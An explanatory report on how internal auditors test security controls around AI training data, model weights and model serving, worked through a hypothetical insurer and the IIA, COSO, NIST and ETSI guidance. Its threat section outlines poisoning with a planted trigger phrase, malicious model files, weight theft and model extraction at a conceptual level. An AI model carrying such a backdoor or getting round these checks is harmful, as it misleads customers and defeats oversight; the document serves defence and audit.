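# Internal audit of prevention and detection controls in AI data pipelines and model serving

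## What internal auditors test in an AI system

Internal auditors test their own organisation's governance, risk management and controls. They report to the board and work independently of the managers who run those controls. Their work gives the board assurance, meaning an evidence-based conclusion about the controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, date the discipline to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. AI systems give these auditors unfamiliar things to check: the data that trains a model, the servers that answer users' requests, and the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which let anyone who holds the file run the model.

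The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's worldwide association, sets the rules for internal auditing. Under its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), auditors may give reasonable or limited assurance, depending on which procedures they carry out, when, and how extensively. Reasonable assurance needs more evidence. A rapid review, which Gomez and colleagues estimate takes six to eight weeks, provides only limited assurance.

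### The three lines

Board members typically meet a few times a year and have other jobs. *The Three Lines Model* (IIA, 2020) points out that they can ask management how things are going, but they also need an answer from someone who is not responsible for the result. The position paper, which the IIA updated in 2024, sorts the roles into three "lines".

A hypothetical insurer has downloaded a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. The insurer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 10 million letters from past claims and offers the result to its claims staff and customers. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

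The insurer's first line is the people who deliver the service and run its controls, such as the engineers in charge of training jobs and the managers who approve access to claim letters. The second line provides expertise on risk and challenges how the first line manages it. It includes compliance staff and the security specialists who write the rules for handling model files. Internal audit is the third line. The first two lines can overlap in practice. The IIA's *Auditing Cybersecurity Operations* puts IT and security teams in both, because they build controls as well as oversee them. If the team that scans the insurer's model files for malicious code also wrote the scanning policy, its report that scanning works is useful, but the board has reason to want a second opinion.

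The IIA's conditions for independence include accountability to the governing body, unrestricted access to people, resources and data, and freedom from interference in planning and doing audits. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, who heads the audit function, and can meet that person without management present. Auditors also don't give assurance on anything they run now or ran recently, so a qualified third party has to do it instead. That rule is hard to follow for AI because few people understand the systems. An insurer with one machine-learning specialist on its audit team will be tempted to have that person help design the approval process for new models. Gomez and colleagues see the same problem when auditors come from technical teams, and recommend a cooling-off period.

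### From claim letter to answer

A data pipeline is the set of systems that collect, filter, label, store and deliver training data. Claim letters reach the insurer as scanned post, email attachments and uploads to a customer website, and collection software copies them into one place. Filtering jobs remove duplicates, unreadable scans, names and bank details, and label each letter by type of claim. The cleaned letters go into cloud storage, where they may sit for months before anyone trains a model on them.

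In fine-tuning, a training job reads the letters and the downloaded model and produces new weights. The job logs in with a service identity, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. An engineer then enters the new version in the model registry, which lists the insurer's model versions and their approval status. After a manager approves the version, the serving system loads it and begins to answer requests. Engineers call this stage model serving, or inference.

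| Stage | What an attacker could steal | What an attacker or an error could alter | What could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Letters with medical and bank details | The mix of letters, through forged claims | Uploads, so that new kinds of claim never reach the dataset |
| Filtering | Temporary copies that still contain names | Labels, or the rule that strips out names | A job halfway through, leaving a partial dataset |
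| Storage | The whole dataset in one download | Letters, after they have passed the checks | Access to the data, after deletion or a ransomware attack |
| Fine-tuning | New weights and the training job's password | Training code, settings or the downloaded model | A training run, with the loss of days of computing time |
| Model registry | The locations of model files and the keys to them | An approval status, or the file behind an approved entry | New releases, and the return to an older version |
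| Model serving | Customers' requests, and weights from memory | Answers, or the standing instructions the model gets | The service to staff and customers |

Copies of the same weights exist in the training job's output folder, in the storage behind the registry, on every machine that serves the model, and in backups. An auditor who tests only access to the registry has therefore tested the protection of just one copy. The fine-tuned weights need more secrecy than the original download, which anyone can get, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, in this case other people's insurance claims. Removing names helps, but a letter about an unusual accident can still identify its writer.

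### Five threats

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. A fraud ring might submit a few hundred letters in which an odd phrase always appears with a generous settlement, hoping the model learns the connection. The model may behave normally on letters without the phrase.

Malicious code can arrive inside a model file or a software package (ready-made code that engineers install from a public collection). Some file formats for model weights allow instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file, so an engineer who loads a tampered model can give an attacker control of the training machine.

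Theft of weights means copying the weight file itself from storage, a backup or a running server. The thief can then run the model outside the insurer's logging and usage limits, and can keep searching it for claimants' details even after the insurer changes its passwords.

In model extraction, an attacker with only query access sends a model many requests and uses the answers to train an imitation or, in some cases, to work out part of the model's parameters. The attacker may be a paying customer, so login restrictions do little to stop this. The insurer therefore relies on limiting query volume and detecting unusual patterns of use.

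The last threat is that an intruder takes over the serving system through a flaw in its software or an administrator's stolen password. The intruder can then read customers' requests, change answers, use the expensive processors for other work, or break into the claims database that the model queries.

### Controls, on paper and in use

The IIA defines a control as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. Prevention controls aim to stop an attack or error before it does harm, and detection controls aim to reveal an attack or weakness so that someone can act on it. For theft of model weights, a permission that keeps most staff out of the storage folder is a prevention control, and an alarm on unusually large downloads is a detection control. The IIA also counts penetration testing, in which specialists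 try to break in with permission, as detection because it reveals weaknesses. Speed matters a good deal in detection. Copying 140 GB over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, so if an analyst reads the alarm the next morning, the insurer learns of the theft too late to prevent it.

Any control can fail in its design or in its operation, and auditors test the two separately. Suppose the insurer requires a manager to approve each person's access to the weights, and software removes that access after 90 days unless the manager renews it. The rule covers only staff accounts. Training jobs use service identities, whose access never expires, and several engineers know the passwords. This is a failure of design effectiveness, because the weights would be exposed even if everyone followed the rule.

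Suppose the insurer extends the rule to service identities and stores their passwords in a system that engineers cannot read. An auditor reviewing the first six months finds that the software that removes expired access stopped running in March, and nobody noticed. The control is still well designed, but it fails the test of operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked as described throughout the period.

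Financial auditors also test a control's design separately from its operation. Under *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) standard for external audits of controls over financial reporting, the auditor tests design by asking whether a control would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed, and tests operation by checking whether they did. The PCAOB adds that a control can count as effective despite some deviations, since no system gives absolute assurance. That tolerance makes sense for invoices, where a few errors seldom distort a year's financial statements. It is poorly suited to model weights, because someone could copy the whole file through a single account that should not have access.

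### How an engagement runs

An engagement, or single audit assignment, starts with a risk assessment, for which the auditors read policies and earlier reports, interview staff and watch the process at work. The IIA requires them to consider fraud specifically and to rank risks by significance, usually measured by likelihood and impact. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative risk register for a frontier AI company, in which theft of weights by a state scores 15, tied for the highest, and internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. The insurer's scores would differ because a foreign state has little use for a claims model, whereas a fraud ring would gain a lot from influencing one.

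The auditors then set the objectives and scope, naming the systems and the period they will cover. If management withholds people or data, the auditors first try to resolve the matter with management. If that fails, the chief audit executive takes it to the board, and the auditors have to explain the limitation in the final report.

The auditors next identify the audit criteria, which are the rules or standards they compare their findings against. The IIA requires them to use the organisation's own criteria where these are adequate, but for AI they often will not be. The insurer's data policy, for example, may set strict rules for customer databases but not mention model weights, so an engineer who handles weights carelessly breaks no rule. In that case, the auditors agree better criteria with senior management or the board before testing, and write them down to prevent later disputes.

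A work program sets out the tasks, the methods and who does what, and the chief audit executive approves it before testing starts. If the auditors plan to test a sample, the program also identifies the population (the complete set of items the test should cover) and states whether the results can be applied to all of it. The example annual plan in Gomez and colleagues allots 80 to 100 days to each engagement.

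During testing, the auditors compare the criteria with the actual situation, called the condition. A gap between the two is a potential finding. In the insurer's case, the criterion is that unrenewed access ends after 90 days, and the condition is that 14 accounts kept it for longer. Each of the 14 is an exception, a tested item for which the control did not work. The auditors and management then look for the root cause. Here, an engineer switched off the removal software during a move to new servers, and there was no alarm to report that it had stopped. The effect is that any of the 14 accounts could have been used to copy the weights. Removing the 14 permissions would close the gap for now, but only an alarm on the software would address the cause.

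The report must include significant risks, an overall conclusion that acknowledges what works, and, for each finding, the name of the person responsible and a date for the repair. If management disagrees, the auditors must let both sides state their positions, but they need not change a result without a valid reason. They later check that the repair has happened. If a repair misses its date, the chief audit executive must judge whether senior management, by delaying, has accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates.

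### What counts as good evidence

The IIA requires the information behind a finding to be relevant, reliable and sufficient. Information is relevant if it fits the engagement's objectives and scope and contributes to the results. It is reliable if it is factual and current. It is more reliable when the auditor obtained it directly or from an independent source, when other information corroborates it, or when it comes from a well-controlled system. It is sufficient if a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

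A screenshot of the permissions page, emailed by the engineer who manages the permissions, passes the first test but does poorly on the other two, because it shows a single moment that the engineer chose and no one can reproduce it. A full export that the auditor pulls from the cloud provider's system, with the query and date on file, does much better. If relevant evidence does not exist, the auditors must consider whether its absence is itself a finding. For example, an insurer that keeps no record of who approved a model for release has a problem even if every release was harmless.

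Some ways of gathering evidence persuade more than others. The PCAOB ranks four of them, from weakest to strongest, by the evidence they ordinarily produce. Applied to the 90-day rule, they look like this:

1. Inquiry: the auditor asks the platform manager whether access expires.
2. Observation: the auditor watches the removal software run one evening.
3. Inspection: the auditor reads the approval records and the software's log for the six months.
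4. Reperformance: the auditor works out from the approval records who should have access today, and compares the answer with who does.

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. The manager in the example would have answered yes in good faith. Observation is limited because people and systems tend to behave properly while someone is watching, and watching a control one evening in May does not show whether it worked in March. The strength of inspection depends on how reliable the records are, which the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15* ties to their nature and source. A log that the engineers under audit can edit is weaker evidence than one they can only read.

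The ranking comes from financial audit and fits prevention controls best. Detection controls are harder to test because a year may pass without any alarms to inspect. The insurer would see an empty list of alarms whether nobody had attacked or the alarm was broken.

### Auditing the controls and evaluating the model

Most outside testing that AI developers commission examines the model's behaviour, such as whether it gives dangerous instructions or deceives users. Gomez and colleagues call this a model-level audit. They contrast it with system-level audits, which cover access, logging, monitoring, incident response and the protection of weights, and with governance-level audits, which cover who makes decisions and on what information. Testing prevention and detection controls in a data pipeline or serving system is system-level work.

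A model can be stolen and still pass every behavioural test, and the insurer could guard its letters and weights flawlessly while serving a model that gives customers wrong advice about their cover. A system-level audit, in the terms Gomez and colleagues use, can establish whether the organisation would notice and contain a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, but it cannot measure how often jailbreaks succeed. Neither behavioural tests nor audits fully cover poisoning. Behavioural tests will probably miss a planted phrase that the testers never think to type, and an audit of the pipeline can show that outsiders had a way to insert letters but not what the model learned from them.

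Gomez and colleagues also judge that system-level findings stay valid for longer, since infrastructure changes through deliberate decisions while attackers keep inventing new prompts. They offer no measurements to support this, and it seems to overstate how stable infrastructure is. Attackers also search for flaws in serving software, so a server can become vulnerable even if nobody at the insurer has changed it. Their discussion of the 2017 breach at Equifax, the credit-reporting company, makes a stronger case for system-level work. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures that auditors could have approved in a governance-level audit, but attackers got in through known software flaws that the company had left unpatched.

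## What existing audit guidance says about cybersecurity operations

If an insurer's data policy does not mention model weights, its auditors need criteria from elsewhere and will probably start with their own profession's publications. The IIA publishes Global Technology Audit Guides (GTAGs), which are recommended, and a newer series of Topical Requirements, which are mandatory. One of each deals with cybersecurity. The 2022 text of the guide barely covers AI, with one mention of machine learning as something monitoring tools might use, and the requirement does not mention AI at all.

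### The 2022 guide

The IIA published *Auditing Cybersecurity Operations: Prevention and Detection* in May 2022 and replaced it in February 2025. The first edition still shows in some detail what the IIA told its members to check, because it includes a test for each control. It covers the controls that a chief information security officer (CISO) usually manages, not those of the chief information officer (CIO), who runs IT. In many organisations, neither reports to the other.

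The IIA groups the controls under three objectives: security in design, prevention and detection. Each control has a short description, a test of a sentence or two, and a much longer list of references to outside frameworks. The frameworks are COBIT, from the professional association ISACA; the CIS Controls, from the Center for Internet Security; and two from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Auditors can take the question to ask about each control from the IIA, but they have to find most of the detail in these frameworks.

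Security in design covers the security team's role in governance, in planning and building systems, and in controlling access. Auditors look for evidence that security staff reviewed the architecture of important systems, assessed vendors and tested new products. The IIA also suggests looking at budgets and unfilled posts, because funding and staffing limit which controls an organisation can run.

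In the most concrete test under this objective, the auditors check whether key applications send their logs to the security team's monitoring tools. Someone has to choose which events each system records, such as a new account or an increase in an account's privileges, and then set up the connection. If the insurer's data scientists built their training platform without consulting security, the platform may send no logs, and the monitoring team would have no way to see an intruder there.

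For prevention and detection, the guide has eight main tests. The right-hand column applies each one to the insurer.

| Control | What the auditors determine | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Whether the ciphers are strong enough and the keys well protected | Who can use the key that unlocks the stored weights |
| Antivirus software | Whether it protects sensitive resources, ideally under a policy the CISO approved | Whether it runs on the machines that open downloaded model files |
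| Data loss prevention (software that stops sensitive data from leaving) | Whether the CISO has set criteria for using it, and whether systems and data that meet them have it | Whether claim letters and weight files meet the criteria |
| Email protection | Whether the platform's own safeguards have the right settings, and whether the organisation has evaluated extra ones | Whether filters check the attachments that arrive with claims |
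| Security training | Whether the right people complete general and specialised courses, and whether the CISO follows up | Whether machine-learning engineers take the course for developers |
| Monitoring | Whether it covers sensitive systems, and whether the tools use their available capabilities | Whether it covers the training platform and the serving machines |
| Vulnerability scanning | Whether teams fix weaknesses by the deadline and escalate them where appropriate | Whether the scans include the serving software |
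| Penetration testing | Whether the organisation tests high-risk environments and fixes what the testers find | Whether the model registry counts as high-risk |

Most of these tests establish that a control exists, covers the right things and has the CISO's approval. Vulnerability scanning is the exception, because its test also measures performance. An auditor can take every weakness the scanner found in a year, compare the dates of discovery and repair, and count the late repairs. At Equifax, that count might have been high. However, scanners compare an organisation's systems with a database of known weaknesses in commercial software, so they cannot detect a forged claim letter or a mislabelled dataset.

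In its guide, the IIA expected an audit to spend "a considerable amount of its resources" on monitoring. The guide lists some of the traces that attacks leave in logs, including connections to unknown outside systems, accounts that gain permissions, and logging that someone has switched off. It also describes honeypots (decoy servers that attract intruders) and threat hunting, in which analysts search for attackers who have got past the other controls.

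The proposed audit objectives address only coverage and configuration. The IIA's questions for planning an engagement include whether the organisation would know quickly if someone had breached its defences, and checking coverage and configuration does not fully answer that question. For example, the insurer's download alarm could cover the right storage folder and have the right settings, but send its messages to an engineer who no longer works there. The reference list includes an item from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework on testing detection processes, but the IIA did not turn it into an audit step.

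### What the guide leaves to others

Network segmentation divides a network into zones so that an intruder in one zone cannot move freely into the rest. In 2022 the IIA conceded that there was a good argument for including segmentation in an audit of cybersecurity operations, but left it to other guides because the CIO's staff usually manage it. It likewise left most access controls to other guides, mainly one it has since updated as *Auditing Identity and Access Management, 2nd Edition* (2024). It assigned software patching to a guide on business applications, and the intrusion detection built into network equipment largely to one on mobile computing. A more recent related guide, the IIA's *Auditing Computing Infrastructure and IT Operations* (2025), covers the hardware and software that organisations run.

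The IIA made this division to keep each engagement to a manageable size, but it suits model weights poorly. A thief's ability to steal a 140 GB weights file depends largely on who can read the file and where the training servers can send data. An auditor who worked from the 2022 guide alone would test neither in any depth. The division also depends on every system belonging to either the CIO or the CISO. A data-science team that rents its own cloud machines may answer to neither, so both audits could miss its systems.

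Service identities have a similar problem. The guide's glossary defines a user as a person or a program acting for a person, so a training job's account is in scope. But to test access in this kind of audit, the IIA suggested checking whether the CISO had put in place standards and reviews for non-employee accounts and for login methods. A reader could easily take "non-employee accounts" to mean contractors' accounts.

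The IIA's older *Cybersecurity Toolkit*, from 2021, is more specific on some of these points. It includes steps for checking that networks are separate when their data differs in sensitivity, that developers cannot get into the live versions of applications they wrote, and that administrators prevent the use of group accounts for sensitive operations. The insurer would fail the last check because several engineers know the training job's password.

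### The second edition

The IIA issued the second edition on 12 February 2025, and the change it announced was alignment with the Global Internal Audit Standards. The 2022 edition was based on the previous standards and cited them by their old numbers. Otherwise, the summary of the IIA's *GTAG* (2025) describes much the same guide, which directs auditors to widely used frameworks and covers system planning, prevention and detection. Perlego's *GTAG* (2025) listing, on a bookselling site, gives a length of 33 pages and the same main chapters as before: an introduction, a chapter on cybersecurity operations controls, and a conclusion.

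The chapters of the two editions match, but some tests from 2022 may not appear in the 2025 edition, so an auditor who needs a current criterion should take the wording from the newer text. The IIA's *GTAG* is now free only to members, while anyone can read the 2022 text, so a web search may well turn up the older edition.

### A mandatory baseline

The IIA's *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* took effect on 5 February 2026, a year after publication. It is mandatory for assurance work and recommended for advisory work. It contains 17 requirements, which the IIA calls a minimum baseline.

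Auditors assess four aspects of governance: whether the organisation has a cybersecurity strategy whose progress and budget the board reviews, whether it updates its policies, whether it has assigned roles and periodically checks the skills of the people in them, and whether it discusses threats and weaknesses with everyone affected, including vendors.

Six items concern risk management. The organisation should include cyber threats in its risk assessment, manage them across all departments, and name a person or team to monitor and report on them. It should escalate a risk quickly once it reaches an unacceptable level. Managers should review control failures and make staff aware of the risks. The organisation should also have a process for responding to incidents and recovering from them, and test it periodically.

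The seven control requirements cover:

- protection of systems and data by the organisation's own controls and its vendors', with periodic evaluations of whether those controls are functioning
- training that maintains technical security skills
- continuous monitoring of new threats and vulnerabilities, and improvements in response
- security throughout the life of hardware, software and vendor services, from selection to disposal
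- configuration, user devices, encryption, patching, user access, monitoring of availability and performance, and security in software development
- network controls, including segmentation, firewalls, limits on outside connections and intrusion detection
- security for email, browsers, messaging, cloud services, file sharing and the like

Segmentation and user access are both on the list, so an auditor can no longer leave them out just because another guide covers them.

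The requirement applies when cybersecurity is the subject of an engagement in the audit plan, when someone requests such an engagement outside the plan, or when the topic comes up during other work. The last case matters for AI because, for example, the insurer's auditors might be reviewing whether the claims model treats customers fairly and discover that anyone in the company can open the folder containing the model's weights. They would then have to consider which of the 17 requirements apply. The IIA's *What are Topical Requirements?* states that this decision is based on a risk assessment and professional judgement.

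Auditors must keep evidence that they considered each requirement, and a written reason for each one they exclude. Suppose the insurer's auditors exclude the last control requirement because nobody reads email on a training server. This would be a mistake, because the requirement also covers cloud services and file sharing, which is how the claim letters reach the server. The written reason would let a reviewer spot the mistake. Outside quality assessors, who check whether audit functions follow the IIA's rules, read these records.

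Auditors can spread the requirements over several engagements and record the coverage in the annual plan or working papers. They can also use another framework, such as NIST's or COBIT, provided they can show that it covers the applicable requirements.

### The box-ticking objection

The IIA released a draft of the requirement for public comment from April to July 2024 and received 913 completed surveys from 104 countries. The IIA's *Report on the Development and Public Consultation Processes* describes respondents as generally satisfied, although agreement ranged from 40 to 89 percent depending on the question. The survey had no question on whether the requirement should be mandatory, because the IIA had already decided that it would be. Many respondents wrote in the comment boxes that they would have preferred a recommendation.

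Some of them also warned of a "checklist mentality" and doubted that the requirement would improve audits or security. The IIA replied that auditors assure stakeholders that an organisation meets baseline expectations, and that consistent minimum coverage is worth having. This reply mostly restates the document's purpose. The IIA gives better answers elsewhere in the report, where it stresses that auditors use judgement about what applies, that the level of detail should depend on the risk, and that written reasons for exclusions let others review those judgements.

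These answers guard fairly well against auditors skipping a subject, but much less well against auditors covering every subject thinly. An auditor who writes "the insurer has a process for managing user access" has addressed the requirement on paper, and a quality assessor who reads the file will find no gap. The mandatory text does not specify how many accounts to test or over what period.

The wording adds to the problem because the IIA describes the requirement as a way to assess the "design and implementation" of controls, and implementation is a lower bar than operating effectiveness. The insurer had implemented its 90-day rule, but the rule still lapsed in March. One requirement calls for periodic evaluations of whether controls are functioning, but management can carry those out, and the auditor could simply confirm that they happen. Auditors can test further, and the IIA expects them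 to do so where the risk is high. The objection therefore seems right about what the text guarantees but too pessimistic about what a good auditor can do with it.

Commenters also complained about the paperwork and the burden on small audit teams. The IIA answered that a minimal baseline should not be hard to implement and gave everyone a year to prepare. It also moved its more detailed suggestions into a separate, optional user guide, which shortened the mandatory part but left the specifics to auditors' discretion.

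### Guidance written for AI

The IIA has a separate framework for auditing AI, which it updated in September 2024 to say more about generative AI and large language models. The framework includes a checklist that the IIA describes as a quick-start guide for organisations to adapt. The IIA's summary (2024) lists five uses for the framework, including reviewing AI strategy, helping management write policies, and evaluating "controls over data, algorithms, and cybersecurity". An auditor can cite the last of these to justify putting an AI system's security in scope, but "controls over data" could mean anything from encrypting claim letters to checking that they are labelled accurately.

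In August 2026, IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools*, a set of four questionnaires. One helps an audit committee judge whether the audit plan covers AI adequately. The others address the board's oversight, management's risk assessment, and management's handling of AI risks and controls. Questionnaires are a reasonable way to begin, but the answers are a form of inquiry, so auditors need other evidence to support them.

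The IIA's article *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance* is just as general. It recommends asking whether the organisation protects access to data and uses encryption. The insurer's platform manager could truthfully answer yes to both while half the engineering team knows the password that decrypts the files.

The most detailed of these documents on AI is *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which the IIA and four accounting and finance associations sponsor. It applies the 17 principles of COSO's general internal control framework to generative AI. Under the principle on technology, COSO advises organisations to treat models and the products of fine-tuning as configuration items. In practice, that means restricting access to them, requiring documented approval for changes, and having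 different people make and approve each change. For important uses, COSO also recommends an AI "bill of materials" with enough information for an investigation, such as the model version, its parameters, and logs of prompts and outputs.

The insurer's auditors can use this as a criterion for the model registry, which falls short if an engineer can replace the file behind an approved entry without a second person's approval. However, COSO's emphasis is on unauthorised change. It asks for access restrictions but does not discuss model theft, and it deliberately leaves out network security and other traditional IT controls, which it considers necessary but already well covered.

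COSO also argues that generative AI moves the line of defence from servers to user interfaces and the data a model draws on. That fits a company that rents a model over the internet, but the insurer runs its own copy, which could be stolen from its servers.

COSO's listed risks of data ingestion include "poisoned or manipulated inputs" and the loss of provenance records, which show where data came from. By ingestion, COSO mostly means using AI to read incoming documents, such as invoices and contracts. Its suggested controls include human review of uncertain readings, two reviewers for each new document template, format checks and anomaly alerts. Audit evidence would include written procedures, a list of approved sources and a plan for retention and encryption.

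A fraud ring's letter could pass nearly all of these controls. It would arrive in the usual format through the customer website, an approved source, and the system would correctly record its origin. Only the anomaly alerts might catch it, and COSO does not specify what should trigger them. COSO's controls on data transformation are easier to apply here. They include comparing the data before and after each step, which at the insurer would show whether a filtering job had dropped letters it should have kept.

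COSO's best advice on detection is in its guidance on AI systems that look for fraud and errors. It suggests measuring how well such a system would have done on past cases, giving every rule that suppresses alerts an expiry date, and requiring two people to approve changes to the detection rules. This advice also applies to monitoring tools that don't use AI, so an auditor could apply it to the alarm on large downloads and would learn more than from checking that the alarm exists.

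Auditors who need criteria specific to machine learning have to use more technical documents, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and NIST's draft overlays for AI.

### Criteria without results

All this guidance rests on professional judgement. The IIA drew on its own volunteers and on advisers from firms such as Deloitte, Protiviti and PwC for the Topical Requirement, and three professors and two practitioners, from EY and Meta, wrote COSO's guidance. These people know how audits go wrong, so their agreement is a sound basis for deciding what to check. However, none of the documents measures whether a control stops attacks, so they are weak evidence that one does. The 2022 guide describes awareness training as "often touted" as one of the most important preventive controls but gives no figure for how many attacks it prevents. COSO promises that its templates will cut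 the time to put controls in place from months to weeks but provides no data to support this, and its case examples do not name the companies involved.

The insurer's auditors can therefore cite the Topical Requirement when they report that the training servers should be on a separate part of the network. To find out whether those servers can send 140 GB to an outside address, the auditors need the firewall's settings and permission to attempt the transfer.

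## How the checklist changes for machine learning infrastructure

Several technical catalogues partly explain how access, configuration, scanning and monitoring apply to a training job or a weights file. NIST has drafted two, one for its SP 800-53 security controls and one for its Cybersecurity Framework. The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is further along and includes audit steps.

### NIST's draft overlays

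SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for the sixth control on access, and a number in brackets marks an enhancement that an organisation can add. Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An overlay adjusts the selection for a particular technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the security of an AI system depends closely on the IT infrastructure it runs on, and many organisations already use SP 800-53 controls and know how to assess them. These are the reasons for extending the catalogue instead of writing a new one for AI.

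For a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of its first AI overlay and the method behind it. NIST starts with its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which numbers each type of attack, and matches the attacks and their remedies to SP 800-53 controls. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have because they belong to the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the controls to a use case. It can change a control's wording, add to the accompanying discussion, or fill in blanks that SP 800-53 leaves open, such as how often to scan.

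The insurer's auditors should first check the assumption that the SP 800-53 moderate baseline is already in place. US federal agencies have to follow SP 800-53, but an insurer may have implemented half of the baseline or none of it, and advice on scanning model files is of little use if nobody scans the servers. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

The outline covers only predictive AI. Its two use cases are a system that predicts equipment failures from sensor data and one that screens job applicants' résumés. The insurer's language model would fall under a planned volume on generative AI, but the insurer's auditors can still draw on the résumé case because the two systems work in much the same way. In both, people outside the organisation send in documents, a model processes them, and the organisation later updates the model with the results.

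Least privilege (AC-6) means giving each account only the access it needs. NIST extends the discussion from people to services, models and pipelines. It suggests "unique, non-shared identities" for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents, and service accounts that can reach only specific datasets, model files and machines. At the insurer, any engineer who knows the training job's password can currently do everything the job can, and the logs show only the job's name. Under NIST's suggestions, the job would get its own identity, which could read the cleaned letters and write to one output folder.

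A baseline configuration (CM-2) is the agreed set of software and settings for a system, which lets a reviewer spot later changes. NIST adds machine-learning libraries, data and pipeline configurations, and model configuration files to this baseline. NIST applies the control to training and maintenance but not to deployment. This seems too narrow, because the insurer's serving system adds standing instructions to every customer's question, and anyone who edits them changes the model's answers without changing its weights.

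Impact analysis (CM-4) is the review of a change before it goes live. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, so the analysis should cover the data pipeline and machine-learning libraries as well as the servers. For example, if the insurer's engineers loosened the rule that removes duplicate letters, a reviewer who checked only the servers would miss the change, and a fraud ring could then submit the same forged letter 200 times and give it 200 times the weight in training.

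NIST specifies the scanning frequency that the vulnerability scanning control (RA-5) leaves open. Organisations should scan when they deploy a system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk. NIST does not define "significant", so the insurer could define it as any new weights, any new version of the serving software, and any change to the code that reads incoming letters.

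SC-7(10), the enhancement on preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data), is not in the moderate baseline, so an organisation can comply with the whole baseline and never test whether data can be exfiltrated. NIST assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, where ordinary IT methods may prevent it, and focuses on what leaks when people use the deployed model. It suggests testing for seeding, in which an attacker introduces data into the model to extract more of its training data. This approach addresses model extraction better than theft of weights, which is possible as soon as the training job writes them to a file.

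Automated monitoring (SI-4(2)) is in the moderate baseline. NIST extends it to every interaction with the training data and all activity around the deployed model. The tools should detect poisoning attempts, as well as responses outside established limits, which can be a sign of extraction. This is difficult because the insurer would first have to define normal use, and a few hundred forged letters among 10 million may well fall within that definition.

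The outline has draft text for 11 controls, but NIST changes none of the requirements themselves. Apart from the scanning frequency, all the new material is in the discussion sections, which are guidance and in which NIST often asks organisations only to "consider" something. An auditor therefore cannot cite the outline to report that a shared training password breaks a NIST requirement. To give the auditor a firm criterion, the insurer would have to adopt unshared identities as its own rule. NIST lists another 48 controls as candidates, without draft text, including the two most relevant to poisoned letters and swapped model files, which are provenance (SR-4) and the integrity of software and information (SI-7).

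NIST has repeatedly missed its target dates for the overlays. It once aimed to issue a first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. By January 2026, the target had moved to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. As of early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no overlay draft newer than the January outline. The series is due to be finished in 2027 if resources allow.

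On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project, replacing "Securing AI Systems" in the title with "Super Intelligence Systems", because an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep their wording, so auditors should search under both names. If they use the outline, they should cite it as a draft and give its date.

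### The draft Cyber AI Profile and a European standard

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes instead of controls. One outcome, for instance, is that an organisation manages the credentials of its users, services and hardware. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes what AI changes about each outcome for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The insurer's auditors mainly need the guidance on securing AI systems.

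The insurer's data policy does not mention model weights. Megas and colleagues write that a model is generally as sensitive as its training data and the data it can access while answering. The insurer's 140 GB weights file therefore belongs in the same class as its claim letters, and the policy's restrictions on the letters should also apply to it.

They also want organisations to track hyperparameters as carefully as software. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose for a model, such as how many times training goes through the letters. Logs should include the settings used when the model answers, and backups should include validated model versions, clean training data and configuration files. An insurer that backs up only its latest weights could restore the model after a ransomware attack but not after poisoning, because the backup would be poisoned too.

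Megas and colleagues warn that predicting the effect of a change to a model can be difficult or impossible without making the change and testing the result. If they are right, an impact analysis written before testing is weak evidence. An auditor who applies CM-4 should ask for test results from the changed model, dated before a manager approved the change.

The draft also gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. These priorities will probably be dropped, which makes them a poor basis for planning an audit. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written after the draft had received more than 1,400 comments, gives dropping them as the preferred option, because priorities differ by industry and could soon go out of date, and because an organisation might struggle to get money for something NIST had given the lowest priority. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas,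 Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) also lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes of the January discussion. As of mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page showed no later draft and gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The European standards body ETSI has finished its standard on baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, EN 304 223, so auditors can cite a stable text. It grew out of a British government code of practice and has 13 principles, arranged in five stages from design to end of life. Much of it overlaps with NIST's drafts, but the last stage adds the disposal of data and models to the insurer's checklist. When the insurer retires a model, an engineer marks the version as retired in the registry, but this doesn't delete any copies of the weights.

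### Audit steps in the AI Controls Matrix

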